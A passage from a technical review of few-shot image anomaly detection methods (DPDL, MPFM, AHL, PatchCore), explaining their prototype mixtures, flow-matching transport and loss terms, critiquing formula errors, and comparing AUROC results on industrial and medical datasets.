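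The original method, by Korotin and colleagues, doesn't have this problem. It subtracts the average of a similar logarithm over samples from a fixed target distribution, and nothing cancels that term. In DPDL, the target consists of the prototypes, which move during training.

The printed formula may differ from the code that produced the results. The formula could also help for reasons largely unrelated to prototypes. At the start of training, when every variance is 1 and ε is 0.001, ϖ depends much more on a feature vector's length than on its direction. The loss then makes normal vectors short and anomalous ones long, rather like Deep SAD with its centre at the origin. DPDL's scoring heads, adapted from DRA, also learn to separate the two groups.

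### Spreading features over a hypersphere

The second new part of DPDL is a dispersion loss, which spreads the features apart. DPDL scales every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters and all the vectors lie on a hypersphere, a sphere in many dimensions. With U = N + M training examples and scaled vectors x̂ᵢ, the loss is

(1/U) Σᵢ log [ (1/(U − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(κ⟨x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ⟩) ].

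The constant κ is 10. If all the vectors point in the same direction, every inner product is 1 and the loss is 10. Three vectors at angles of 120° to one another have inner products of −0.5, which gives a loss of −5.

The loss is partly meant to stop the network from mapping every input to almost the same point, a failure that *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* calls "catastrophic collapse". Deep SAD's fixed centre also guards against this. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) associates an even spread of features with preserving as much information as possible. Features that retain more detail about each photograph are more likely to capture an unfamiliar dent.

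Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) had used a similar loss in CIDER, an OOD detector described in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They argue that unfamiliar inputs often lie between known classes. A fox, for example, may lie between cats and dogs, so moving cats and dogs apart makes the fox easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CIDER's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.877, against 0.861 for the best competing method. On photographs of places, CIDER scored lower than that method, with 0.734 against 0.776.

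CIDER spreads only the class prototypes, and a second loss keeps each example close to its own prototype. DPDL's dispersion loss spreads individual examples and ignores their labels. If a carpet detector applied this loss to all 280 normal images and ten labelled anomalies, 93% of the pairs it pushed apart would consist of two normal images.

*Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) argues that losses that push normal examples apart conflict with one-class detection, which tries to bring them close together. *Deep Contrastive One-Class Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) also says that spreading normal examples evenly "somewhat contradicts" the one-class aim, although its detector combines the two.

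*ADPretrain* (2025) avoids collapse without spreading the features. Its loss pulls normal features into a sphere of fixed radius and stops pulling once they are inside, so the features of good parts can still differ within the sphere. It also stops pushing anomalies away once they are far enough outside.

DPDL reduces the conflict by giving the dispersion loss a small weight and applying it to the features before the bridge carries them to the prototypes, so the loss doesn't directly spread out where the features end up. A weight of 0.01 worked best on the seven larger datasets, while a weight of 1 worked best on the two smallest. Raising κ usually improved results up to 10, but higher values sometimes made them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that too much spread makes it harder to tighten the boundary around normal data.

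### The anomaly score

DPDL computes its final score from three heads:

S = S_r + S_a − S_n.

S_a scores patches and S_n scores normality, in the same way as DRA's heads. S_r is also a residual score, but in place of DRA's average of normal images it uses the most probable prototype c. Its input is the difference between the transported features ψ(x) and that prototype's mean, divided by the prototype's spread:

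(ψ(x) − μ_c) / σ_c.

If a prototype has mean 3 and spread 0.5, a transported feature at 3.2 has a residual of 0.4, and one at 4.5 has a residual of 3. Because the difference from the mean is divided by the spread, the same difference gives a smaller residual when the prototype's spread is wider.

DPDL's prototypes describe normal data, but its score still depends on the anomalies used in training. The head that turns residuals into S_r is a classifier that learns from the labelled anomalies and from CutMix pseudo-anomalies, so a large residual doesn't guarantee a high score. If these anomalies all had residuals near +3, the classifier could score a residual of −3 as very normal, just as DevNet can give the wrong score to a dent that lies on the opposite side from the scratches.

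### Results on seen and unseen anomalies

The table shows DPDL's AUROC, with its lead over AHL in brackets. Wang and colleagues took AHL's results from the original paper. The hard setting applies only to the first six rows. The MVTec AD row includes carpet and metal nut.

| Collection | General, ten labels | General, one label | Hard, ten labels | Hard, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.988 (+0.035) | 0.914 (+0.037) | 0.956 (+0.007) | 0.941 (+0.009) |
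| Metal nut | 0.996 (−0.002) | 0.948 (−0.004) | 0.978 (+0.006) | 0.944 (+0.005) |
| AITEX | 0.975 (+0.050) | 0.838 (+0.104) | 0.798 (+0.051) | 0.753 (+0.046) |
| ELPV | 0.937 (+0.087) | 0.897 (+0.069) | 0.818 (+0.030) | 0.762 (+0.022) |
| Mastcam | 0.934 (+0.079) | 0.838 (+0.095) | 0.778 (+0.057) | 0.733 (+0.060) |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.939 (+0.059) | 0.821 (+0.053) | 0.864 (+0.010) | 0.715 (+0.009) |
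| MVTec AD | 0.977 (+0.007) | 0.927 (+0.026) | – | – |
| Optical | 0.983 (+0.007) | 0.915 (+0.027) | – | – |
| SDD | 0.996 (+0.005) | 0.917 (+0.008) | – | – |
| BrainMRI | 0.969 (−0.008) | 0.893 (+0.027) | – | – |
| HeadCT | 0.981 (−0.018) | 0.865 (+0.040) | – | – |

In the hard setting, which tests only unseen anomalies, DPDL led AHL on all six collections, by an average of 0.027 with ten labels and 0.025 with one. Its average lead on the same collections was about twice as large in the general setting, so the general results overstate its improvement on unseen anomalies.

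The results for metal nuts with labelled scratches come closest to the factory's problem. In Wang and colleagues' class-by-class results, ten labelled scratches gave DPDL an AUROC of 0.992 on the other three kinds of defect, slightly below AHL's 0.999. With one labelled scratch, DPDL scored 0.936 and DevNet 0.952. DPDL's largest gains came on the Mars images. When all ten labelled images showed mineral veins, it scored 0.766 on the other classes, compared with 0.650 for AHL.

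With ten labelled anomalies, DPDL's AUROC fell from 0.975 in the general setting to 0.798 in the hard setting on AITEX, and from 0.934 to 0.778 on Mastcam. These drops don't directly measure how much unseen anomalies lower AUROC, because only the hard setting leaves the seen anomaly class out of the test set.

Different test sets probably don't explain most of the fall, though, because KDAD, which trains only on normal data, scores about the same in both settings. If DPDL detected anomalies purely by their distance from normal data, its results should be similarly stable. The large falls suggest that it relies heavily on labelled examples of the anomaly types it is tested on.

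The results with one label are harder to explain. On Mastcam, one label leaves at least ten of the eleven classes unseen in either setting, yet DPDL scored 0.838 in the general setting and 0.733 in the hard one. DRA's scores differed by only 0.025. If DPDL scored 0.733 on unseen classes in both settings and ranked the seen class perfectly, that class would have to make up about 39% of the test anomalies to produce the 0.838. One class may be much larger than the others, or the two experiments may differ in some other way.

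### What the parts contribute

Wang and colleagues removed the prototypes and the dispersion loss in turn, and AUROC fell each time. Removing the prototypes did the most damage on the industrial datasets. They also tested different combinations of the scoring heads. These are the results in the hard setting with ten labels:

| Heads | AITEX | ELPV | Mastcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.723 |
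| Residual and normality | 0.758 | 0.802 | 0.736 |
| Residual and patch | 0.781 | 0.811 | 0.762 |
| All three | 0.798 | 0.818 | 0.778 |

The residual head alone did about as well as AHL, which scored 0.747, 0.788 and 0.721 on these collections, so most of DPDL's lead on AITEX and Mastcam appeared only when the other heads were added. The patch head, which looks for local signs of anomalies, added two to three times as much as the normality head. It is therefore hard to attribute DPDL's success with unseen anomalies to its description of normal data alone.

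Wang and colleagues say that removing the residual head causes the largest drop, and conclude that this head matters most. But every combination they report includes it, so their results can't show what happens without it.

They also tested 8, 16, 32 and 64 prototypes. AUROC generally rose up to 32, but 64 was too many, especially on AITEX, Mastcam, MVTec AD and Hyper-Kvasir. They argue that too few prototypes lose information about normal data, while too many make the description less compact. In the one-feature example, one prototype can't separate the two normal groups, while an unnecessary third prototype at 0 would make the anomaly count as normal.

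*Pro-AD* (Zhou and Pan, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in normal-only detectors that reconstruct an image's features from prototypes. Such a detector reconstructs normal images poorly if it has too few prototypes, but if it has too many, it can combine them to reconstruct anomalies well, so the reconstruction error no longer reveals the anomaly. Zhou and Pan therefore use more prototypes but restrict how the detector combines them.

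Wang and colleagues tested the number of prototypes only in the general setting, so the best number for unseen anomalies could be different.

### A rare good part and a hidden dent

A tight description can wrongly exclude good parts. Suppose a few good nuts come from an unusual batch and have the value +6 in the one-feature example. Under the two Gaussians at −3 and +3, the density at +6 is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, half the density at 0, so the detector would rank these good nuts as more anomalous than the real anomaly. Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly say that DPDL's prototypes miss rare normal patterns and cause false alarms.

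Adding a prototype doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the codebook minimises the average squared distance, which favours common patterns. Suppose there are 1,000 good nuts, ten of them at +6 and the rest split evenly between the two main groups. Placing a third prototype at +6 reduces the total squared distance by about 88, slightly more than the reduction of about 79 from using it to split one of the main groups in two. With only five nuts at +6, the reduction there is about 45, so the extra prototype goes to a main group instead. DPDL's later training can move the prototypes, but rare examples also have little influence on an average loss.

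The opposite failure occurs if the network gives a dented nut the same features as a good one, because no arrangement of prototypes can then separate them. This could happen if the dent is so shallow that it barely changes the reflected light, or if training makes the network discard the relevant details, as it can in Deep SAD. The dispersion loss favours features that differ between photographs, but those differences may reflect lighting or position rather than the dent.

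The bridge can also hide an anomaly that the network has preserved, as when it carries an input of 0 to −3 or +3. The input to the residual head then looks like a good part. The patch and normality heads use the features from before the transport, so they can still detect the difference. But they learned to detect anomalies from scratches and pasted rectangles, so whether they flag the dent depends on how much it resembles those.

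## Mixture models and flow matching

DPDL's 32 prototypes form a Gaussian mixture, and a Schrödinger bridge moves image features towards them. In 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced MPFM (Mixture Prototype Flow Matching), which keeps the mixture but moves the features with flow matching instead, a technique from image generation. MPFM also adds a score that depends directly on the density of normal data.

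### Density and soft assignment

A Gaussian mixture with weights π_k, means μ_k and one standard deviation s_k per component has the density

p(y) = Σ_k π_k N(y; μ_k, s_k²I),

To draw a value from the mixture, one picks component k with probability π_k and then draws from its Gaussian. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a value y came from component k:

p(k | y) = π_k N(y; μ_k, s_k²I) / p(y).

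These probabilities are soft assignments because they can divide an input between components, whereas k-means clustering assigns each input entirely to the nearest centre.

Suppose, as before, that good nuts lie around −3 and +3 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A nut at 0 belongs to each component with probability 0.5. A nut at 0.2 belongs to the component at +3 with probability 0.99, although the density is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.4 at +3. A confident assignment is therefore no evidence that an input is normal. The assignment probability only compares the components with each other, so an anomaly detector needs to use the density instead.

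### Learning velocities

Flow matching learns how to move points so that one distribution turns into another. Training starts from pairs, each with a starting point z₀ and a destination z₁. On a straight path between them, the position at time t is

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁,

and the velocity is always z₁ − z₀. A network sees z_t and t and learns to predict this velocity by minimising the squared error. To move a new point, the detector asks the network for a velocity, takes a small step, and repeats this until t reaches 1.

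Where several paths cross, training with squared error makes the network predict their average velocity. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) proves that the averaged velocities still produce the right distribution at every moment, even though few points follow the paths used in training.

The averages can cause errors in a detector that takes large steps. Suppose the prototypes and the good nuts both lie at −3 and +3, and training pairs nuts with destinations at random. Half of the paths from −3 stay there, with velocity 0, and half go to +3, with velocity 6. The average velocity is 3, so a single step from t = 0 to t = 1 would move a good nut from −3 to 0, where the anomaly lies. With very small steps, the nut would drift towards 0 and then return to about −3.

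Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Mixture Flow Matching Models*, addressed this problem for image generation by having the network predict a whole mixture of velocities:

q(u | z_t) = Σ_k π_k(z_t) N(u; μ_k(z_t), s²I).

At −3, this mixture can put half its weight on velocity 0 and half on velocity 6, so a step drawn from it leads to one of the two groups instead of the gap between them. All components share the standard deviation s, because separate covariance matrices can make training unstable. Chen and colleagues prove that the mean of the best-fitting mixture still equals the true mean velocity, whatever the value of s. With one component and s = 1, the method reduces to ordinary flow matching.

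The proof also implies that a perfectly trained mixture gives the same result as ordinary flow matching if the detector moves features by the mean velocity alone. The mixture makes a difference only if the detector samples from it, takes large steps or uses the likelihoods.

The choice of pairs also matters. In an experiment on image generation methods, *Guidance Without Labels* (2026) starts the flow from a fitted Gaussian mixture and tries to reproduce a checkerboard pattern. With suitable pairing, the pattern was recognisable after four steps. The mixture without suitable pairing and an ordinary Gaussian start both did worse at every number of steps.

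### MPFM step by step

MPFM first uses ResNet-18 to turn each photograph into a feature vector. It then divides the normal vectors into 32 clusters with K-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out its initial centres. Each cluster's centre becomes the initial mean of a prototype, and the cluster's share of the data becomes that prototype's weight. The shared variance starts as the average squared distance between a vector and its cluster centre, divided by the number of dimensions in the vector. For the nuts at −3 and +3, two components would start with the correct means, equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.5.

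A shared variance is less suitable if the groups differ in spread. Suppose one group has a standard deviation of 0.2 and another, equally large, has 1.0. The shared standard deviation is √0.52, or about 0.72. An anomaly 1 unit from the narrow group's centre is five of that group's standard deviations away, but only 1.4 of the shared ones, so it looks ordinary.

The next step trains a network to predict the mixture of velocities that carries normal features to the prototypes. For normal examples, the loss is the average of −log q(u | z_t), so training raises the likelihood of the correct velocity. For labelled anomalies, the loss is the average of +log q(u | z_t), so training lowers that likelihood.

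At test time, the anomaly score is

S = S_g + S_a + S_r − S_n.

The last three scores are the patch, residual and normality scores that DPDL also uses. The new score, S_g, is the negative log-density of the transported feature under the prototype mixture. In the example with two groups of nuts, S_g is about 0.9 at +3, 5.4 at +4.5 and 18 at 0. Unlike DPDL's residual head, S_g gives similar values on both sides of a prototype, which should help detect a dent that lies on the opposite side from the scratches.

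That works only if the dent is still far from the prototypes after transport. With random pairing, an anomaly at 0 has two equally likely velocities, −3 and +3. Their mean is 0, which would leave the anomaly where it is, but a velocity drawn from the mixture carries it to a prototype, where S_g is low. MPFM's training discourages this for labelled scratches but not for dents.

The paper doesn't make clear how features move along the path. It doesn't specify the pairing or whether the detector samples a velocity or uses the mean. Its closed-form steps run backwards in time, from the prototypes to the image features, while S_g requires the opposite direction. The derivation also assumes that the far end of the path is standard Gaussian noise instead of the prototype mixture. The main text gives the velocity as (z₁ − z₀)/t, which is ten times too large at t = 0.1. The appendix defines it as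 z₁ − z₀, so the division by t is probably a misprint.

### An anomaly term without a lower limit

The part of the loss that lowers the likelihood of anomalies can fall forever. With one feature, one component and s = 0.5, the log-likelihood of a velocity at distance d from the predicted mean is

log q = −0.23 − 2d².

This is about −2.2 at a distance of 1, −200 at 10 and −20,000 at 100. But the loss for normal examples can't fall below 0.23 if s is fixed. A network could therefore keep reducing the total loss by making worse and worse predictions for the ten labelled scratches, even after it had stopped improving on good parts.

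With one component, the anomaly term is a subtracted squared distance between velocities. Ruff and colleagues tried a term of the same form for Deep SAD, and it made training diverge.

Wang and colleagues describe no margin or cutoff that would stop this. Training lasts only 1,000 iterations, so the loss may not have time to diverge. The same network also has to predict velocities for normal data, which limits how far off its predictions can be for anomalies with similar features. Neither guarantees a sensible result. The term only makes the network avoid the velocity that leads to the paired destination, and doesn't specify where an anomaly should go.

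*Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SDGAD, which detects anomalies in streams of interactions, such as payments between accounts. To avoid overfitting to the labelled anomalies, SDGAD pushes their features away from the origin only until they pass a set radius. A normalising flow, which computes exact densities through a chain of reversible transformations, then estimates the log-likelihood of normal data. Because log-likelihoods are "unbounded below", SDGAD rescales them to between −1 and 0.

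### Prototype collapse

A mixture can have 32 components but use only a few of them. In prototype collapse, several components move to nearly the same place, or nearly all the data are assigned to one component. The detector then loses its separate descriptions of nuts lying face up and face down.

MPFM includes a term that is meant to prevent this. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature y reduces uncertainty about its component c:

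I(y; c) = H(c) − H(c | y).

H(c) is the entropy of the components' overall use, −Σ_k π_k ln π_k, and is highest when the data are spread equally across all components. H(c | y) is the average entropy of the soft assignments, and is lowest when each feature clearly belongs to one component.

High mutual information between the component c and the feature y rules out two kinds of collapse. If all the data go to one component, H(c) and H(c | y) are both 0, so the mutual information is 0. If two equally used components coincide, every assignment is 0.5 and both entropies are ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for entropies based on natural logarithms), so the mutual information is again 0. If the two components are equally used and every feature has assignments of 0.99 and 0.01, H(c) is still 0.693 but H(c | y) is 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.64.

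However, the printed loss has the wrong sign. Training minimises a sum that includes λL_mim, with λ = 0.1 and

L_mim = average of Σ_k p(k | y) ln p(k | y) − Σ_k π_k ln π_k.

The first part is −H(c | y) and the second is H(c), so L_mim equals the mutual information. In the example, the well-separated mixture adds 0.064 to the loss and neither collapsed mixture adds anything. Minimising this formula would therefore encourage the collapse it is supposed to prevent. The appendix repeats the error. It derives an expression for the mutual information and states that maximising it is equivalent to minimising L_mim, but then gives the same expression for L_mim.

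The experiments suggest that the code used the opposite sign, since a term that promoted collapse would be unlikely to improve results. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 increased AUROC from 0.972 to 0.982 on MVTec AD and from 0.948 to 0.965 on Hyper-Kvasir, and removing the term lowered results moderately.

Even with the sign corrected, the mutual information estimate can still be wrong, because the formula uses the mixture weights π_k as the share of the data assigned to each component, and the two can differ. If both weights stay at 0.5 while the network maps every feature to +3, the formula gives 0.69, the maximum for two components, although the true mutual information is 0. Calculating H(c) from the average soft assignments would avoid this error.

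Wang and colleagues also say that the term separates normal data from anomalies. The formula contains only normal examples, so any such effect must be indirect.

### Is DPDL unimodal?

The MPFM paper claims to fix a weakness in DPDL, which it says assumes that normal data are "uni-modal", meaning that their density has a single peak. But it also describes DPDL's prototypes as a set of simple Gaussian distributions.

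The second description matches the DPDL paper, in which Wang and colleagues define a mixture of 32 Gaussians. A mixture density can have many peaks. For example, a mixture with prototypes at −3 and +3 has two peaks.

More charitably, "unimodal" could refer to each prototype alone. The MPFM paper also objects that DPDL's prototypes are isolated and lack a common structure. But each of MPFM's prototypes is also a single Gaussian, and its mixture formula doesn't link the components. Every mixture that MPFM can represent is a special case of DPDL's in which all the variances are equal.

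The real differences lie elsewhere.

| | DPDL | MPFM |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 32 Gaussians, each with its own variances | 32 Gaussians with one shared variance |
| Initial variance | 1 | Average spread within the clusters |
| Transport | Schrödinger bridge | Flow matching with a mixture of velocities |
| Extra loss term | Spreads all features apart | Mutual information, on normal data only |
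| Scores | Patch, residual, normality | The same three and the negative log-density |

The claim that MPFM handles rare normal patterns better is also doubtful. K-means minimises the same squared distance as DPDL's codebook, so a few good nuts from an unusual batch may again not get their own component. If they do get one, its small weight raises their anomaly score. The experiments measure AUROC on whole test sets, without separately measuring false alarms on rare normal patterns.

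### MPFM's results

The table shows MPFM's AUROC, with its lead over DPDL in brackets. Wang and colleagues took the results for DPDL from the original paper.

| Collection | General, ten labels | General, one label | Hard, ten labels | Hard, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.990 (+0.002) | 0.916 (+0.002) | 0.966 (+0.010) | 0.949 (+0.008) |
| Metal nut | 0.998 (+0.002) | 0.954 (+0.006) | 0.983 (+0.005) | 0.951 (+0.007) |
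| AITEX | 0.992 (+0.017) | 0.854 (+0.016) | 0.816 (+0.018) | 0.772 (+0.019) |
| ELPV | 0.962 (+0.025) | 0.914 (+0.017) | 0.832 (+0.014) | 0.779 (+0.017) |
| Mastcam | 0.968 (+0.034) | 0.852 (+0.014) | 0.815 (+0.037) | 0.760 (+0.027) |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.965 (+0.026) | 0.847 (+0.026) | 0.873 (+0.009) | 0.739 (+0.024) |
| MVTec AD | 0.982 (+0.005) | 0.938 (+0.011) | – | – |
| Optical | 0.992 (+0.009) | 0.931 (+0.016) | – | – |
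| SDD | 0.999 (+0.003) | 0.944 (+0.027) | – | – |
| BrainMRI | 0.984 (+0.015) | 0.924 (+0.031) | – | – |
| HeadCT | 0.999 (+0.018) | 0.878 (+0.013) | – | – |

MPFM led in every comparison. In the hard setting, its average lead over DPDL was 0.016 with ten labels and 0.017 with one. The lead was about the same on the same six collections in the general setting, so unlike DPDL's lead over AHL, it doesn't shrink when the seen class is removed from the test set.

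Some of the gains reported in the paper's text don't match its tables. For Mastcam in the hard setting with ten labels, the text gives a gain of 1.9 percentage points, while the table shows 3.7. With one label, the text gives 3.9 points for AITEX and 1.3 for metal nuts, while the table shows 1.9 and 0.7.

Six of the 34 gains are smaller than the standard deviation of MPFM's results over five runs. One is on Hyper-Kvasir in the hard setting with ten labels, where the gain is 0.009 and the standard deviation 0.017. The other five are in the general setting, on carpet with ten labels and on carpet, metal nuts, AITEX and HeadCT with one. On metal nuts in the hard setting with ten labels, the gain of 0.005 is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.004. The gains on Mastcam in the hard setting are clearer, at 0.037 with ten labels (standard deviation 0.005) and 0.027 with one (standard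 deviation 0.013).

MPFM still does much worse in the hard setting than in the general one. With ten labels, its AUROC drops from 0.992 to 0.816 on AITEX and from 0.968 to 0.815 on Mastcam.

### Where the improvement comes from

Wang and colleagues also removed two of MPFM's scores in the general setting with ten labels. The last column is the mean over seven collections, the four shown plus Optical, BrainMRI and HeadCT.

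| Detector | AITEX | ELPV | Mastcam | Hyper-Kvasir | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDL | 0.975 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.960 |
| MPFM without density score | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| MPFM without residual score | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| MPFM without either | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Full MPFM | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.980 |

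Without the density score, MPFM uses the same three kinds of score as DPDL and has almost the same mean. The new transport and the mutual-information term therefore brought no overall gain without the density score. DPDL also has a mixture, so adding a density score to it would be a useful test.

The version without either prototype-based score uses only patch and normality scores, similar to two of DRA's heads. It still reached 0.929 on ELPV and 0.937 on Mastcam, compared with 0.845 and 0.848 for the full DRA. Training the flow may improve the ResNet-18 features that these scores use, or other training details may explain the difference. In a further experiment, removing the whole prototype-and-flow component caused large drops, particularly on AITEX and Mastcam, which is consistent with the first explanation.

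The number of components had less effect. These results are also for the general setting with ten labels.

| Components | MVTec AD | AITEX | Hyper-Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.960 |
| 32 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.965 |

On MVTec AD and Hyper-Kvasir, the gain from increasing the number of components from 8 to 32 was smaller than the standard deviation with 8. With 64 components, AUROC on AITEX fell to 0.989, again by less than the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many components split coherent patterns into redundant pieces. Extra components don't always do harm, though. In the checkerboard experiment in *Guidance Without Labels*, 64 components still converged on the eight squares.

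MPFM with 8 components also beat DPDL with 32 on AITEX (0.980 to 0.975) and Hyper-Kvasir (0.954 to 0.939). This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that MPFM wins by describing more patterns of normal data.

Wang and colleagues adopted 32 components and λ = 0.1, the settings with the highest AUROC in these tests, and the same scores appear in the main results. If they chose the settings by their test results, part of MPFM's lead could come from tuning. The differences between settings are about as large as many of its leads over DPDL. Hossain and colleagues found the same kind of risk with stopping points on graphs.

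### High density is not always normal

A density score has a weakness in high dimensions, because the density of a Gaussian is highest at its mean but almost no data lie there. MPFM flattens a grid of features into one vector. If the grid has 14 by 14 patches with 512 features each, as in DRA, the vector has 100,352 entries. A typical draw from a Gaussian with s = 1 then lies about 317 from the mean, and its negative log-density is about 50,000 higher than at the mean.

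An anomaly that makes a photograph blander than usual could move the photograph's features towards a prototype's mean and lower its S_g below that of every good part. These figures exaggerate the effect because real features depend on each other. Unless the detector rescales S_g, such large values would also outweigh the other three scores. The printed formula contains no rescaling, although the algorithm lists learned parameters for this score.

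Tian and colleagues discuss the same geometry, in which normal features tend to gather near the surface of a sphere and leave the inside empty. A detector that accepts the whole ball therefore also accepts anomalies in the middle. To avoid this, SDGAD trains normal features to stay between two spheres with the same centre and treats the space inside the inner one as a departure from normal too. They tested it on six datasets of changing graphs, with no labels, limited labels and very few labels, and report that it consistently outperformed the comparison methods.

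### Scoring the movement itself

S_g depends only on where a feature ends up, so an anomaly whose feature moves a long way to reach a prototype gets the same S_g as a good part whose feature was already there. Several recent detectors score the movement instead, but they train only on normal data, so they can't learn from the factory's ten scratches.

*Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that turns random noise into normal images. To test a photograph, the method draws straight paths from noise to that photograph and compares the velocity along each path with the velocity the network predicts. On a photograph of a dented nut, the two should differ most around the dent, because the network has learned only paths to undamaged metal. They differ somewhat even for good parts, because the network predicts an average over many possible images. The method combines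 several paths to make the score more robust. It was competitive with other methods on MVTec AD and VisA, another collection of industrial defects.

Two related methods need only one step. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) applies the learned velocity once and measures how far the input still is from the target distribution. *Flownomaly* (2026) uses a single velocity prediction to estimate what a normal version of the photograph would look like, then scores the difference between the photograph and the estimate. For a dented nut, the estimate should show the nut without the dent, so the difference indicates both the fault and its location.

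*GPFlow* is closer to MPFM because it moves features step by step towards learnable Gaussian prototypes. It needs only a handful of normal examples per class and works with both the appearance and the 3D shape of an object. The term "multi-modal" in its title refers to these two kinds of data, not to a density with several peaks.

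## What a few labels add over normal data alone

A detector that trains only on normal data can't learn from the factory's ten scratched parts, but they can't mislead it either. Labels are therefore worth using only if a detector does better with them than a good normal-only detector does without them. Wang and colleagues don't test this in the MPFM paper, because the six detectors they compare with MPFM all learn from labelled anomalies.

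### AHL and PatchCore

Zhu and colleagues did compare AHL, their method that simulates the open-set test during training, with two normal-only detectors, KDAD and the stronger PatchCore. PatchCore uses a pretrained network to compute features for patches of normal images and stores a representative subset of these features in a memory bank. It scores a new image by how far the features of its most unusual patch are from the nearest stored features.

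The table shows AUROC in the general setting, with ten labels for AHL. The last column is for a version of DRA whose ten labelled anomalies cover every class in the test.

| Dataset | KDAD | PatchCore | AHL | DRA, all classes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.863 | 0.992 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| ELPV | 0.744 | 0.916 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Mastcam | 0.642 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.877 |
| SDD | 0.842 | 0.873 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
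| HeadCT | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| AITEX | 0.576 | 0.783 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| BrainMRI | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.401 | 0.494 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Optical | 0.579 | – | 0.976 | 0.982 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that AHL substantially outperforms both normal-only detectors, but one of them, PatchCore, beat AHL on MVTec AD and ELPV. On MVTec AD, PatchCore even beat DRA trained with labels for every class.

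The measured benefit of labels depends heavily on which normal-only detector is the baseline. On the eight datasets with a PatchCore result, AHL's mean AUROC is 0.23 higher than KDAD's but only 0.12 higher than PatchCore's. Experiments that use KDAD as the only normal-only detector, such as the one that introduced the hard setting, can therefore make labels look much more useful than they are.

Two newer detectors that use labels, DPDL and MPFM, score higher than PatchCore on ELPV, at 0.937 and 0.962. On MVTec AD they score 0.977 and 0.982, below PatchCore's 0.992. These differences don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the standard PatchCore uses a much larger network (WideResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18) but smaller images (224 by 224 pixels instead of 448 by 448).

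Scores from other papers are also hard to add to the table, because datasets with the same name can contain different images. ELPV has 2,624 images, but the benchmark uses only 2,223. Zhu and colleagues say they split the normal images 3:1 between training and testing on every dataset except MVTec AD, but by their own counts the ratio is about 2:1 for SDD and 22:1 for Mastcam.

### When normal data are enough

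PatchCore works well when new normal images closely resemble the stored ones. This is true of MVTec AD, where each detector handles a single product or surface and good examples look much alike, so a patch that resembles no stored patch is strong evidence of a defect. Solar cells also have a regular layout, which may explain PatchCore's success on ELPV.

On Hyper-Kvasir, by contrast, PatchCore's AUROC of 0.494 is no better than chance. The dataset's normal images show several parts of the digestive tract. Suppose healthy tissue varies so much that a new normal patch typically lies 2 units from the nearest stored one. If disease shifts such a patch by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, the diseased patch lies √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 units, away. Distance alone barely separates the two, but a few labelled lesions can teach a detector which direction indicates disease.

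AITEX may cause similar trouble because it mixes seven fabrics. A thread pattern that is normal in one fabric could be a defect in another, but with a shared memory bank it would count as normal in both.

A shortage of normal images doesn't seem to explain the pattern. BrainMRI and HeadCT have only 73 and 75 normal training scans, and PatchCore scored 0.754 and 0.864 on them. But the toothbrush category of MVTec AD has only 60, and PatchCore must have scored at least 0.88 on it, because its mean over all fifteen categories was 0.992 and it could have scored at most 1 on each of the others. How much the normal images vary probably matters more than how many there are. Zhu and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

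### How much of the lead is on unseen anomalies

AHL beat PatchCore on six datasets, but three of them (SDD, BrainMRI and HeadCT) have only one anomaly class. On those three, the labels helped AHL detect more anomalies of the kind it had already seen. Zhu and colleagues also take the similar scores of AHL and the fully labelled DRA as a sign that AHL generalises to unseen anomalies, but when a dataset has only one anomaly class, any ten labels cover it.

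The hard setting would be a better test, but the published comparison with PatchCore covers only the general setting. KDAD's AUROC differs by less than 0.01 between the two settings, so PatchCore, which also doesn't use labels, would probably score about the same in both. The table therefore roughly compares PatchCore's scores in the general setting with the hard-setting scores of three detectors given ten labels.

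| Collection | PatchCore, general setting | AHL, unseen classes | DPDL, unseen classes | MPFM, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEX | 0.783 | 0.747 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| ELPV | 0.916 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.832 |
| Mastcam | 0.809 | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.494 | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.873 |

If the estimate is right, AHL's advantage over PatchCore on AITEX and Mastcam comes from the seen classes. On AITEX, AHL led by 0.142 in the general setting but would trail by 0.036 on unseen classes. On those classes, MPFM would be slightly ahead of PatchCore on AITEX, about level with it on Mastcam and well behind it on ELPV.

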